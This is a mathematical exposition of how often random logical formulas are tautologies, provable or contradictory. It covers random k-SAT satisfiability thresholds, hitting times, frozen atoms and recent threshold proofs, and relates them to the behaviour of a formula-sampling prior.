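Tautologies and contradictions are wasted draws, because neither changes which worlds remain possible. If they carry a fraction w of the weight, the first informative sentence takes 1/(1 − w) draws on average. For very long and/or formulas, w is 58% with one atom and 33% with three. Wasted draws only slow down a sampler that runs forever, but a sampler that stops early depends more on its completion rule because of them. Random k-clauses are never tautologies or contradictions, because the k atoms in a clause are all different.

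Logicians have studied the share of tautologies most closely for formulas whose only connective is implication. Kostrzycka and Zaionc (2006), in *Asymptotic densities in logic and type theory*, report that about 72.4% of long formulas are tautologies when the language has one atom, and 51.9% when it has two. Adding negation to the one-atom language lowers the share to 42.3%.

With more atoms, the share falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is now the number of atoms. Every implicational formula has the form

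A₁ → (A₂ → (… → (A_j → g))),

with j premises and an atom g as its goal. If one of the premises is simply g, the formula is a tautology of the most obvious kind, called a simple tautology. Zaionc (2003), in *Statistics of implicational logic*, showed that the share of simple tautologies among long formulas approaches (4k + 1)/(2k + 1)².

Zaionc's result has an intuitive derivation. A long formula has j premises with probability j/2^(j+1). One premise makes up nearly all of the formula's length. Each of the other j − 1 is a single atom with probability 1/2, and that atom is the goal with probability 1/k. The chance that none of these j − 1 premises is the goal is (1 − 1/(2k))^(j−1). Averaging over j gives 4k²/(2k + 1)², and subtracting this from 1 gives the result.

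For 100 atoms, simple tautologies make up about 1% of long formulas. All tautologies together make up at most about 3%, based on Moczurad, Tyszkiewicz and Zaionc's upper bound of (3k + 1)/(k + 1)² for k atoms.

In some grammars, adding atoms does not reduce the waste. In Daxner and colleagues' trees with n atoms, the root of a large tree has on average about 2√(2n) literals directly attached. By the birthday paradox, the probability that some atom appears twice among them does not shrink as n grows. Half the time the two copies have opposite signs, and an "or" that contains both p and ¬p is a tautology. In the limit, at least 12% of long formulas are tautologies of this kind, and by symmetry at least 12% are contradictions.

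The simplest tautologies also dominate when the supply of atoms is unlimited. Genitrini, Kozik and Zaionc, in *Intuitionistic vs Classical Tautologies, Quantitative Comparison*, count implicational formulas of length m, treating formulas that differ only in the names of their atoms as the same. The share of tautologies is then about log(m)/m, and almost all of them are simple. (The paper first gave a share e times as large, and the authors corrected it after Pierre Lescanne's simulations disagreed.)

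It follows that almost all classical tautologies of implication are also tautologies of intuitionistic logic, a stricter logic that does not accept "p or not p" as a general law. The exceptions, such as ((p → q) → p) → p, become a negligible share as the number of atoms grows. Genitrini and colleagues conclude that "statistically all true statements are the trivial ones". With two atoms, the intuitionistic tautologies already make up 97% of the classical ones.

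A pure implication grammar would still make a poor sampler. Every implicational formula is true in the world where all atoms are true, so the filter never rejects a formula. The sampler eventually draws and keeps every atom as a formula, so the prior puts all its weight on that one world.

### Provable and unprovable sentences of arithmetic

If the designer starts the sampler with the axioms of arithmetic, a provable sentence wastes a draw, just as a tautology does. A theorem in Calude and Jürgensen's *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* seems to make such waste rare. For any consistent, sound, finitely specified theory strong enough to formalise arithmetic, the probability that a sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that it is true stays above a positive constant. But the probabilities in the proof are shares of all strings of n symbols,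 including strings that are not sentences.

The proof uses program-size complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Theorems are grammatical, so their complexity exceeds their length by at most a constant. For any fixed constant, most sufficiently long strings have a complexity that exceeds their length by more than that constant, because the program must also encode where it ends. The share of strings that are theorems therefore approaches zero as length grows.

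For the true sentences, Calude and Jürgensen consider statements of the form "the complexity of x is greater than m", with m fixed, which are true for every sufficiently long string x. If the wording adds c symbols to x and the alphabet has Q symbols, such sentences make up a fraction Q^(−c) of all strings.

This count requires an encoding in which a sentence can contain any string x unchanged. *Average-Case Hardness of Proving Tautologies and Theorems* (2022) applies the same count to sentences of the form "x has non-zero length", which also keep a positive share and are all provable. An encoding that does not let sentences contain arbitrary strings would avoid this example. But the argument about theorems uses only their grammar, so under that encoding it would apply to every sentence, and the share of true sentences would vanish too.

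The two halves of the theorem contradict each other in any language that can write "0 = 0 or φ" by adding a fixed number b of symbols to φ. Suppose true sentences make up at least a positive share a of the strings of each large length. Then there are at least a × Q^(n−b) true sentences of length n − b. Adding "0 = 0 or" turns each into a different provable sentence of length n, so provable sentences make up at least a share a × Q^(−b) of the strings of length n, and their share cannot tend to zero.

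The claim still fails if we count only sentences. Let S(n) be the number of sentences of length n. A share S(n − b)/S(n) of them are padded, and if this share tended to zero, S(n) would eventually exceed Q^n, the number of all strings of length n. *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (2009) restates the theorem for a wider class of complexity measures, but the padding argument does not depend on the choice of measure.

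The result still holds in part, for sentences that are true but unprovable. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) shows that, in an encoding with constant overhead, their share stays above a positive constant. It does this by counting sentences which state that a particular string has high complexity. Nearly all long strings are complex in this sense, but Chaitin proved that a given theory can prove it for only finitely many of them.

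A sampler that starts from arithmetic should therefore produce both wasted and informative draws, even among very long sentences. But even if a large share of sentences are undecided, many of them may be equivalent. For example, if G is undecided, then so is "G and (0 = 0 or φ)" for every φ, because each of these sentences is equivalent to G. Once the sampler has settled G, drawing any of the others adds no information.

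## When random clauses of equal length first contradict each other

Random and/or formulas vary in length, and some draws are wasted. Drawing from a simpler pool of all k-clauses over n atoms, equally weighted, avoids both complications. With 1,000 atoms, there are 166,167,000 ways to choose three atoms and eight ways to place the negations, so there are about 1.3 billion 3-clauses.

As with and/or trees, sign-flip symmetry makes all worlds equally likely if the sampler draws forever. The symmetry doesn't determine how many clauses the sampler can accept before they contradict each other. For large n, that number is close to n times a constant called the satisfiability threshold.

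### The first rejection

Until its first rejection, the sampler keeps every clause it draws, so the consistency filter tests each new clause against all earlier draws. The first rejection comes at draw m + 1 exactly when some world satisfies the first m clauses but none satisfies the first m + 1. An unfiltered random formula built from the same clauses becomes contradictory at the same draw.

*The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) defines the hitting time H as the largest m for which the first m clauses are satisfiable together. The sampler first rejects a clause at draw H + 1. Until then, the kept theory is an ordinary random formula, so theorems about random formulas apply unchanged. After that, the two processes differ, because the unfiltered formula stays contradictory while the sampler continues with a consistent theory.

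Physicists predict a threshold of about 4.267 clauses per atom for 3-clauses. A sampler with 1,000 atoms would then accept roughly 4,270 clauses before its first rejection. This is about three millionths of the possible 3-clauses on those atoms, so repeated clauses play almost no part in the contradiction.

### The average number of satisfying worlds

The simplest estimate of the threshold comes from counting worlds. Fix one world. A random k-clause is false in it only if all k literals are false, which has probability 2^(−k). The clauses are independent, so m of them are all true in this world with probability (1 − 2^(−k))^m. Adding this up over all 2^n worlds gives the average number of satisfying worlds, where Z is the number for a particular formula:

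E[Z] = 2^n × (1 − 2^(−k))^m.

Since Z is at least 1 for every satisfiable formula, the probability that a random formula is satisfiable is at most E[Z]. With m = αn clauses, the average shrinks to zero as n grows if

α > ln 2 / −ln(1 − 2^(−k)).

For k = 3, the right-hand side is 0.6931/0.1335 ≈ 5.19. Above that density, random 3-clauses are almost surely contradictory. Mathematicians call this argument the first-moment method because the average is the first moment of Z.

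| Clause length | First-moment bound | What is known or predicted about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.41 | exactly 1 |
| 3 | 5.19 | about 4.267 (predicted) |
| 10 | 709.4 | at least 704.94 |

The bound is poor for short clauses but very good for long ones. Achlioptas and Peres proved in *The Threshold for Random k-SAT is 2^k ln2* that the threshold lies below 2^k ln 2 by at most a constant multiple of k. The figure of 704.94 for 10-clauses also comes from them.

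For 3-clauses the discrepancy is large. At density 4.267 the average number of satisfying worlds is

2^n × (7/8)^(4.267n) ≈ 2^(0.178n),

which for 1,000 atoms is about 4 × 10^53. Yet if the prediction is right, a slightly denser formula almost surely has no satisfying world at all.

### Rare formulas with very many solutions

The average of Z can be very large even when nearly every formula has Z = 0. Suppose a formula has 2^(0.3n) satisfying worlds with probability 2^(−0.1n), and none otherwise. The average is then 2^(0.2n), but the probability that a formula is satisfiable goes to zero as n grows.

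Random clauses behave in a similar way, and one can identify the formulas responsible. Let N be the number of different k-clauses. A particular sequence F of m clauses has probability N^(−m), so its share of the average is

N^(−m) × Z(F) / (2^n × (1 − 2^(−k))^m).

Now generate a formula differently. Choose a world uniformly at random, then draw m clauses from among the (1 − 2^(−k))N clauses that are true in it. The result is a planted formula. The sequence F comes up in this way with probability

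2^(−n) × Z(F) × ((1 − 2^(−k))N)^(−m),

since any of its Z(F) satisfying worlds could have been the chosen one. The two expressions are equal. The formulas that make up most of the average are therefore the ones that typically appear when someone fixes a solution in advance.

Literals in a planted formula agree with the chosen world more often than literals in an ordinary random formula. A 3-clause that is true in the chosen world can have any of seven sign patterns. Together these patterns contain 12 literals that are true in that world and 9 that are false, so on average 4/7 of the literals agree with it, compared with half for any given world in an ordinary random formula.

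This makes the signs in a planted formula lopsided. At density 4.267 each atom occurs about 12.8 times. Let D be the number of times an atom occurs without a negation minus the number of times it occurs with one. In an ordinary formula each occurrence contributes +1 or −1 with equal chance, so D² averages 12.8. In a planted formula each contribution leans by 1/7 towards the atom's value in the chosen world. The average of D² becomes

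12.8 + 12.8² / 49 ≈ 16.1.

With many atoms, an ordinary formula almost never has an average so far from 12.8. The formulas that contribute most to E[Z] are therefore extremely rare, and a typical formula has far fewer satisfying worlds than E[Z], even when it is satisfiable.

Abbe and Montanari (2010), in *On the concentration of the number of solutions of random satisfiability formulas*, showed that for large n, (ln Z)/n is usually close to a constant φ that depends on the density, so the number of solutions Z grows roughly as e^(φn). Their result assumes that the probability of a contradiction falls slightly faster than 1/log n, and it may not hold at a countable set of exceptional densities.

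An agent that treats clauses as independent gives each 3-clause probability 7/8 and a conjunction of m clauses probability (7/8)^m. With 1,000 atoms and 4,500 clauses, the conjunction gets a probability of about 10^(−261). Since there are 2^1000 worlds, this implies that about 10^40 of them satisfy all the clauses. But for almost every random set of clauses this size, no world does, so the correct probability is zero.

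The agent's estimate is too high on nearly every formula and far too low on a few. These errors cancel exactly when averaged over all random formulas, so a test that looks only at averages would not reveal them. The agent would also predict the sampler's first rejection at about draw 5,190 instead of draw 4,270. Because it never assigns probability zero to a conjunction, it can condition on a contradictory set of clauses without detecting the contradiction.

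*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of satisfying worlds more carefully, by multiplying in one clause at a time and simplifying after each step so that the description does not grow exponentially. The goal is a low mean squared error over random formulas, which gives rare formulas with huge counts even more weight than an average does. A low error near the threshold might therefore reveal little about whether a typical formula has any satisfying world.

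### Frozen atoms and the chance of a rejection

Suppose a satisfiable formula has f frozen variables, which are atoms that have the same truth value in every satisfying world. The filter rejects a new clause if it contradicts the formula, which happens only if all its literals are false in every one of those worlds. All k of the clause's atoms must then be frozen at the values that make their literals false.

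There are 2n literals altogether. Each frozen atom supplies exactly one literal that is false in every satisfying world, so f of the 2n literals are of this kind. If the k literals are drawn independently, the rejection probability is

(f / 2n)^k.

Here are the values for 1,000 atoms and 3-clauses.

| Frozen atoms | Rejection probability | Roughly one draw in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0125% | 8,000 |
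| 200 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 900 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 12.5% | 8 |

The formula allows an atom to appear twice in one clause. Requiring three different atoms lowers the first value slightly, to about one in 8,200. Gamarnik shows that allowing repeats does not affect the threshold, because the probability that a random formula has no repeated atoms within any clause stays above a positive constant.

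When every atom is frozen, only one world is left, and one clause in eight is false in it. The rejection probability can never be higher than 1/8.

The formula also limits how long a sampler can go without a rejection once many atoms are frozen. If at least half of the atoms are frozen, each draw of a 3-clause has at least a (1/4)³ = 1/64 chance of ending the run, so a run makes at most 64 draws in this state on average before the first rejection. During nearly all of the roughly 4,270 draws, then, most atoms can still be either true or false.

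### A sharp drop whose position might move

Chvátal and Reed conjectured in 1992 that each clause length has a fixed threshold, and they proved that the threshold for 2-clauses is exactly 1. In 1999 Friedgut proved that, for every clause length, the probability that a random formula is satisfiable falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a range of densities that narrows as n grows.

Friedgut's theorem left open where the drop occurs. Under the theorem, the drop for 3-clauses could still have been near 4.2 clauses per atom for every even number of atoms and near 4.3 for every odd number. Each drop would have been sharp, but there would have been no single threshold.

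Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, ruled this out for all sufficiently long clauses. They also confirmed the value that physicists had predicted, which *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* gives as

2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2,

up to an error that vanishes as k grows. The first-moment bound is approximately 2^k ln 2 − (ln 2)/2. For long clauses it is therefore too high by only about half a clause per atom.

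For shorter clauses, one approach to proving that the threshold converges was to bound the scaling window, which is the number of extra clauses needed to bring the probability of being satisfiable down from, say, 90% to 10%. Abbe and Montanari had shown that a window narrower than n/(log n)^(1+δ), for any fixed δ > 0, would be enough. Friedgut's argument, as strengthened by Bourgain, gave a bound of only n/log log n. Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, wrote that good upper bounds for random k-SAT were "completely lacking". Wilson had proved in 2002 that the window cannot be narrower than some power of n.

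Carenini's *The scaling window of random k-SAT* (2026) reduced the upper bound on the window's width to n/log n. This was the first improvement in more than 25 years, but Abbe and Montanari's criterion requires dividing n by slightly more than one power of log n. A second paper by Carenini then lowered the bound to n^(1/2+1/k), which is far below what the criterion requires for every k of at least 3, so each of these clause lengths has a fixed threshold.

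The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a set of manuscripts by an unreleased model, proved the same theorem shortly afterwards by another method. Gamarnik found this proof short and technically readable but cluttered with unusual jargon and redundancies, and rewrote it around its main ideas. Neither proof uses Friedgut's theorem to show that the drop is sharp. OpenAI's proof obtains the sharp drop for random k-SAT as a by-product.

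### How the hitting time leads to a fixed threshold

OpenAI's proof shows that the hitting time H varies little between random runs and that its typical value divided by n cannot keep moving up and down as n grows. Gamarnik derives both from the rejection formula.

**Few atoms are frozen.** By symmetry, the average share of frozen atoms equals the probability that one particular atom p is frozen. We set aside the d clauses that contain p and delete p or ¬p from each, which leaves d clauses of length k − 1 on the other atoms.

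If p is frozen, these shortened clauses must contradict the rest of the formula. Otherwise some world would satisfy both, and p could be either true or false in that world. The rest of the formula is satisfiable on its own, so adding the shortened clauses causes the contradiction.

The filter rejects a random clause of length k − 1 with probability (f/2n)^(k−1), which is higher than for a full clause. The proof replaces each shortened clause with R full clauses, where R is about 2n^(1/k). Together, the full clauses are at least as likely to cause a contradiction as the shortened clause, apart from an error of at most n^(−(k−1)/k). With 1,000 atoms and k = 3, R is 20. If 400 atoms are frozen, a shortened clause causes a contradiction 4% of the time, and 20 full clauses do so about 15% of the time.

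So the probability that p is frozen after m draws is at most the probability that about Rd further full clauses make a satisfiable formula contradictory, plus the error. Write sat(m) for the probability that m clauses on the other n − 1 atoms are satisfiable. The main term is then

sat(m − d) − sat(m − d + Rd).

Since sat(m) never rises and falls by at most 1 in total, these differences sum to at most Rd over all m. The average of d is bounded at any fixed density, so the share of frozen atoms, summed over all stages, is at most a constant times n^(1/k). There are on the order of n stages, so the average number of frozen atoms per stage is also at most of order n^(1/k). This average includes many early stages with few frozen atoms and counts contradictory formulas as having none, so the bound allows a brief burst of freezing just before the contradiction.

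**A concentrated hitting time.** The next part asks how much a single clause can affect H. Deleting clause j can only delay the contradiction, so the new hitting time H_j is at least H. The Efron–Stein inequality, a standard result about functions of independent random inputs, gives

Var(H) ≤ sum over j of E[(H_j − H)²].

A long delay would require clause j to contradict the other clauses while many new clauses do not. But all the clauses come from the same distribution, so if clause j was likely to contradict the others, each new clause is too, and the delay is short. If clause j was unlikely to contradict them, there is usually no delay at all.

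More exactly, let M be the maximum number of draws under consideration, which is a fixed multiple of n, and let q = (f/2n)^k be the rejection probability at each stage. The average squared delay is at most twice the sum over the stages of the average of min(Mq, 1). Because min(z, 1) is never more than z^(1/k), each term is at most a constant times n^(1/k) × f/n. The bound on frozen atoms then makes the whole sum at most of order n^(2/k). Adding this up over all the clauses gives

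Var(H) ≤ C × n^(1+2/k)

for a constant C that depends on k. The standard deviation of H is therefore at most of order n^(1/2+1/k), the same power of n as in Carenini's second window bound.

For 3-clauses this power is n^(5/6). Dividing by n shows that the density at the first rejection varies by at most a constant multiple of n^(−1/6), so halving this bound takes 64 times as many atoms. For 2-clauses the exponent is 1, so the bound does not shrink as n grows.

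The bound also implies the condition that Abbe and Montanari had to assume. When k is at least 3, the probability of a contradiction at any fixed density below the threshold is at most a constant times n^(−(k−2)/(2k)), which falls faster than any power of 1/log n. Their result about the typical number of satisfying worlds therefore holds for these k at every density below the threshold, apart from any exceptional ones.

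**Splitting the atoms into two groups.** Now divide the n atoms into groups of n₁ and n₂, and suppose that f₁ and f₂ of them are frozen. Compare an ordinary random clause with one whose atoms all come from a single group, chosen with probability n₁/n or n₂/n. The rejection probability for the confined clause is

(n₁/n)(f₁/2n₁)^k + (n₂/n)(f₂/2n₂)^k,

and by convexity this is at least (f/2n)^k. For example, take two groups of 500 atoms, with 100 frozen atoms all in the first group. A confined 3-clause has a rejection probability of 1/2 × (100/1000)³ = 1/2,000, four times that of an ordinary one. If each group has 50 frozen atoms, the two probabilities are equal.

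Replacing ordinary clauses with confined ones therefore never makes the formula more likely to be satisfiable. After all the replacements, the formula consists of two separate, smaller ones. When the number of clauses follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that the original formula is satisfiable is at least the product of the probabilities for the two smaller ones at the same density. For the sampler, clauses that mix two subjects are thus no more likely to produce an early contradiction than clauses that keep them apart.

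Let λ_n be the median of H divided by n. At the smaller of the two groups' medians, each small formula is satisfiable with probability at least 1/(2e), where the factor 1/e allows for the random number of clauses. The large one is then satisfiable with probability at least 1/(2e)², or about 1/30. This would not be enough to locate its median if H were widely spread. But H is concentrated, so a probability that stays above a positive constant can occur only at densities below the median or barely above it. The result is

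λ_(n₁+n₂) ≥ min(λ_(n₁), λ_(n₂)) − 5(n₁ + n₂)^(−δ),

with δ = (k − 2)/(4k).

**A limit.** The inequality, which Gamarnik calls a near-superadditivity property, means that joining two groups of atoms can lower the median density only slightly. Adding a single atom also lowers it by at most 4(n + 1)^(−δ). One can build a group of any large size n by repeatedly joining blocks of r or r + 1 atoms in pairs. The losses shrink geometrically as the groups grow, so their total is at most a constant times r^(−δ).

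If λ_r is high for some large r, then λ_n is nearly as high for every n ≥ r². The sequence therefore cannot keep falling back to a lower value, and the first-moment calculation bounds it from above, so it converges to a limit, which is the satisfiability threshold.

### Contradictions without frozen atoms

The proof does not require individual atoms to be frozen. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (Zakharov, 2026) adapts it to clauses that require their k literals to be not all equal. Swapping true and false for every atom turns each solution of such a formula into another solution, so no atom is frozen. The clauses can still contradict each other, because they can fix how atoms relate. An agent might know that p and q have opposite values and still give each a probability of 1/2 of being true.

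Zakharov puts two atoms in the same class if they are equal in every solution or opposite in every solution. A new clause contradicts the formula only if all its atoms belong to one class and its signs make all the literals equal. With random signs, the rejection probability is 2^(1−k) times the sum over classes of (class size/n)^k. For one class of 100 atoms among 1,000 and k = 3, with all other atoms unrelated, this is about 1 in 4,000. The rest of the argument is much as before and gives a fixed threshold for every k ≥ 3.

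Zakharov also proves that removing all the negations cannot raise this threshold. Ordinary "or" clauses behave differently. Without negations they never contradict each other, because the world in which every atom is true satisfies all of them.

### The threshold for 3-clauses

The 2026 proofs show that 3-clauses have a fixed threshold, but they do not give its value. The predicted value, 4.267, comes from the cavity method, a statistical physics technique that estimates a large system's properties from the effect of adding one more part. Its predictions match the proved values for long clauses, but as Gamarnik notes, the method has no general mathematical justification.

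The best lower bound is 3.52. It comes from analysing algorithms that search for satisfying worlds, and two groups of researchers obtained it independently. The upper bound fell from the first-moment value of 5.19 to 4.506 and then to 4.4898. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, lowered it to 4.268, with a proof that the proof checker Lean verifies. The true value therefore lies between 3.52 and 4.268. (The same paper describes the existence of a fixed threshold for 3-clauses as an open question, but the proofs by Carenini and OpenAI settle it.)

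Vorobyev avoids the misleading average by studying how many clauses the best world violates instead of how many worlds satisfy them all. The method gradually replaces 3-clauses with constraints on single atoms. Each replacement keeps one literal of a clause and tosses a biased coin for each of the other two. If both coins come up "false", the remaining literal must be true; otherwise there is no constraint. Once only these constraints remain, each atom can be handled separately. An atom contributes an unavoidable violation if one constraint requires it to be true and another false.

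An inequality relates this simpler system to the original clauses. A finite calculation with exact fractions then shows that at density 4.268 even the best world violates, on average, at least a fixed positive fraction of the clauses. Changing one clause changes the minimum number of violations by at most one, so this minimum stays close to its average. The formula is satisfiable only if the minimum is zero, and the probability of that is therefore at most a constant divided by n.

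At density 4.268, a random formula is thus so contradictory that no small repair can make it consistent. It is not known whether this is also true immediately above the threshold. Gamarnik points out that there could be a range of densities where the clauses are almost surely contradictory but some world violates only a vanishing share of them. He considers it extremely plausible that no such range exists, but proving this would require a much stronger bound on how far the hitting time can stray from its average.

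## What changes when short sentences and common symbols are favoured

The thresholds for k-clauses apply when all sentences have the same length and all atoms are equally common. Demski's grammar meets neither condition, because it favours short sentences and low-numbered symbols. Both preferences make contradictions appear earlier, and either can make the sudden transition gradual.

Adding short sentences to the pool makes little difference by itself. With 1,000 atoms there are 2,000 literals, about 2 million 2-clauses and 1.3 billion 3-clauses. If each were equally likely to be drawn, the first 4,270 draws would include about six 2-clauses and almost certainly no literals. A grammar has a much larger effect because it gives each short length a fixed share of the draws, however many longer sentences there are.

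### Contradictions between single literals

Suppose the sampler draws only literals, and all 2n are equally likely. A contradiction arises when some atom has come up both with and without a negation. After N draws, with N much smaller than n, a given literal has come up with probability about N/2n, so a given atom has come up both ways with probability about (N/2n)². The probability that this has happened to none of the n atoms is

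(1 − (N/2n)²)^n ≈ exp(−N²/4n).

With N = c√n draws, this is exp(−c²/4). Basse-O'Connor, Overgaard and Skjøtt (2025), in *On the Regularity of Random 2-SAT and 3-SAT*, give the same limit and point out that it falls smoothly as c grows, so there is no sharp threshold. With 1,000 atoms, the probability of no contradiction is 90% after about 20 draws and 10% after about 96. With a million atoms, the numbers are about 650 and 3,030. The second number is always almost five times the first, whereas for 3-clauses the ratio approaches 1 as the number of atoms grows.

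The first contradiction takes √(πn) draws on average, or 56 for 1,000 atoms. By then the sampler has fixed the truth values of only about 55 atoms, so roughly 2^945 worlds are still possible. An early rejection therefore does not mean that the theory is nearly complete.

Suppose that literals make up a fixed share ε of the draws and the rest are longer clauses. After m draws there are about εm literals, so the probability of no contradiction is at most about exp(−ε²m²/4n). At any fixed density α, where m = αn, this bound is exp(−ε²α²n/4), which goes to zero as n grows. Such a sampler has no sharp threshold at a linear number of draws, because a contradiction has almost surely appeared long before then. If there are a million atoms and one draw in ten is a literal, the first contradiction comes after about 18,000 draws on average, a density of 0.018.

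For the same total share of literals, contradictions between them also appear later when negated atoms are rarer than plain ones. If a share a of the draws are plain atoms and a share b are negated ones, the probability of no such contradiction is about exp(−abm²/n). The example grammar used earlier for Demski's sampler produces an atom with probability 1/2 and a negated atom with probability 1/8, which gives exp(−m²/16n). Splitting the same total evenly would give about exp(−m²/10n).

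### Literals together with longer clauses

Longer clauses can spread the effect of a literal. If p is true, the clause ¬p ∨ q forces q to be true, which may force another atom. Programs that search for satisfying worlds constantly use this process, called unit propagation. With αn random 2-clauses, each newly set atom forces about α others.

Starting from f random literals, the average number of contradictions follows from a count in rounds. The literals contradict each other about f²/4n times. About αf²/4n of the 2-clauses have both their literals false. The αf newly forced literals contradict each other about α²f²/4n times. The next round repeats the last two steps with αf in place of f, and so on. The total is

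f²/4n × [1 + (α + α²)(1 + α² + α⁴ + …)] = f²/4n × 1/(1 − α).

With f = c√n, the probability of no contradiction is therefore exp(−c²/(4(1 − α))), which Basse-O'Connor and colleagues prove for every α below 1. A formula with fewer literals and more 2-clauses can have the same probability of being consistent. With 1,000 atoms, 63 literals alone have about a 37% chance of being consistent, and so do 32 literals together with 750 2-clauses.

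There is no such exchange with 3-clauses, since the same paper shows that adding them at any density below 3.145 does not change the limit. A 3-clause forces an atom's value only when two of its literals are already false. With c√n literals, this happens in only about 3αc²/4 clauses, however large n is, and the few extra literals that result almost never cause a contradiction.

### Mixing 2-clauses and 3-clauses

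A sampler that draws no single-literal clauses can still have a sharp threshold, even if its clauses differ in length. In the best-studied mixture, 2+p-SAT, a fraction p of the clauses have three literals and the rest have two. Using methods from statistical physics, *2+p-SAT* predicts that for p below about 0.41 the threshold is at density 1/(1 − p), where the 2-clauses alone reach density 1. The 3-clauses therefore don't affect the predicted threshold in this range.

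*Some Results on Random Mixed SAT Problems* (Basse-O'Connor, Overgaard and Skjøtt, 2023) reports that Achlioptas and colleagues proved this for p up to 2/5. A sampler that draws 2-clauses 60% of the time and 3-clauses 40% of the time therefore first rejects a clause after about 1.67n draws. *Tricritical Points in Random Combinatorics* notes that the proof analyses a unit-clause algorithm, which sets atoms one at a time, giving priority to forced ones.

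A short calculation shows where 2/5 comes from. Suppose there are α₂n 2-clauses and α₃n 3-clauses, and the algorithm has set a fraction x of the atoms. A 2-clause is untouched with probability (1 − x)². A 3-clause has become a 2-clause with probability (3x/2)(1 − x)², since one of its three atoms must be set, and set to the wrong value. The number of 2-clauses per remaining atom is then

(1 − x)(α₂ + 3α₃x/2).

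If α₂ is below 1 and α₃ is at most 2/3, this is less than (1 − x)(1 + x), which never exceeds 1. Each forced atom therefore forces fewer than one other on average, and the cascades stay small. When α₂ is close to 1 and α₃ = 2/3, about 2/5 of the clauses are 3-clauses.

The physicists' prediction allows slightly more 3-clauses, about 0.703n. Mathematicians have proved that adding more than 2.17n affects the threshold. *2+p-SAT* predicts that when 3-clauses make up more than about 41% of all clauses, the transition becomes like the one for formulas with only 3-clauses, where the share of frozen atoms jumps instead of growing from zero.

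### Setting atoms before drawing clauses

The literals that the sampler keeps fix the values of some atoms, and random clauses may still contradict those values. Basse-O'Connor and colleagues define the degrees of freedom of a random formula as roughly the number of atoms that one can set, without looking at the clauses, before the formula becomes unsatisfiable.

If f of the n atoms are set, about αn(f/2n)³ of the 3-clauses have all their literals false. When f = c × n^(2/3), this number is αc³/8, and the probability of no contradiction tends to exp(−αc³/8) for densities α below 3.145. At density 3 with 1,000 atoms, this limit predicts that about 123 atoms can be set before the chance of a contradiction reaches one half. For 2-clauses at a fixed density below 1, the number that can be set before a contradiction becomes likely is only of order √n.

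*Degrees of Freedom for Critical Random 2-SAT* (Basse-O'Connor and Skjøtt, 2025) shows that exactly at the 2-clause threshold the number falls further, to about n^(1/3), up to factors smaller than any power of n. At this density each forced atom forces one other on average, so the cascades do not die out quickly. A rough argument gives the same power. A cascade that starts with f atoms lasts for about f rounds and causes about f²/(2n) contradictions in each, or f³/(2n) in total. This total stays small only while f is well below n^(1/3). For a million atoms, the scale falls from 1,000 when the density is below the threshold to 100 at the threshold.

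Rasmussen (2025), who co-wrote these papers, describes the effect in the thesis *Fixing Variables in Random Satisfiability Problems* as a smoothing of the satisfiability curve. For 2-clauses with c√n atoms set, the probability of no contradiction is exp(−c²α/(4(1 − α))), which falls smoothly to zero as the density α rises to 1.

For 3-clauses, the curve cannot be smooth throughout. With n^(2/3) atoms set, it follows exp(−α/8) up to density 3.145, where it is still about 0.67. Vorobyev proved that random 3-clauses are contradictory at density 4.268, so the curve must reach zero by that density, where exp(−α/8) is still 0.59. The curve must therefore depart from exp(−α/8), possibly by jumping to zero, somewhere between 3.145 and 4.268. Rasmussen's simulations suggest that this happens at the satisfiability threshold.

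These results hold only if the values do not depend on the clauses, but the values need not be random. Rasmussen finds that setting each atom to the value that satisfies more clauses considerably improves the chance of a solution. A formula-sampling prior lacks this benefit because it draws literals without regard to the clauses.

### Common symbols

In Demski's grammar, each extra digit makes a symbol's number about ten times larger and its probability 11 times smaller. The probability of symbol i therefore falls roughly as i^(−log 11/log 10), or about i^(−1.04).

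Friedrich, Krohmer and colleagues (2017), in *Bounds on the Satisfiability Threshold for Power Law Distributed Random SAT*, study random k-clauses with this kind of imbalance because in many formulas from industry a few atoms occur very often. In their model the number of atoms that occur x times falls as x^(−β), which corresponds to a weight for the ith atom proportional to i^(−1/(β−1)). A smaller β means a greater imbalance. They prove that if β is below (2k − 1)/(k − 1), random k-clauses are almost surely contradictory at every constant density.

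| Clause length | Critical exponent β | Critical weight of atom i |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | i^(−1/2) |
| 3 | 2.5 | i^(−2/3) |
| 4 | 2.33 | i^(−3/4) |
| Very long | approaches 2 | approaches i^(−1) |

This happens because the few most common atoms keep appearing together in clauses. If the weights fall as i^(−s) with s below 1, each of the k most common atoms has probability of order n^(−(1−s)). A clause then contains exactly these k atoms with probability of order n^(−k(1−s)), so αn draws produce about n^(1−k(1−s)) such clauses. If s is greater than 1 − 1/k, this number grows with n, and eventually the clauses include all 2^k ways of placing the negations, which makes them jointly contradictory.

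Demski's weights correspond to β ≈ 1.96, which is below the critical value for every clause length, so longer clauses cannot restore a threshold at constant density.

When β is above the critical value, formulas are satisfiable at small enough densities. Friedrich and colleagues show this by shortening each clause to its two rarest literals and proving that the resulting 2-clauses are satisfiable. Their upper bound on the density for 3-clauses is 3.71 at β = 2.6 and 4.08 at β = 2.9, compared with 4.67 from the same method when all atoms are equally common. In their model where clause lengths also follow a power law, the shortest clauses determine the critical value of β if the minimum length is at least 2.

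For 2-clauses, Friedrich and Rothenberger (2019), in *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT*, determine exactly when the transition is sharp. Let p_i be the probability of drawing atom i. If the square of the largest p_i is a vanishing share of the sum of all the squares, there is a sharp threshold at

m = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_n²).

Unit propagation explains this formula. Setting atom i forces about mp_i others, and each forced atom is atom i with probability p_i. Each step therefore forces m times the sum of the p_i² on average, and cascades keep growing when this exceeds 1. With equal probabilities, the threshold is m = n, as before. With weights of i^(−1/3) it is 0.75n, and with weights of i^(−1/2) it is 4n/ln n, which is still sharp but no longer linear in n.

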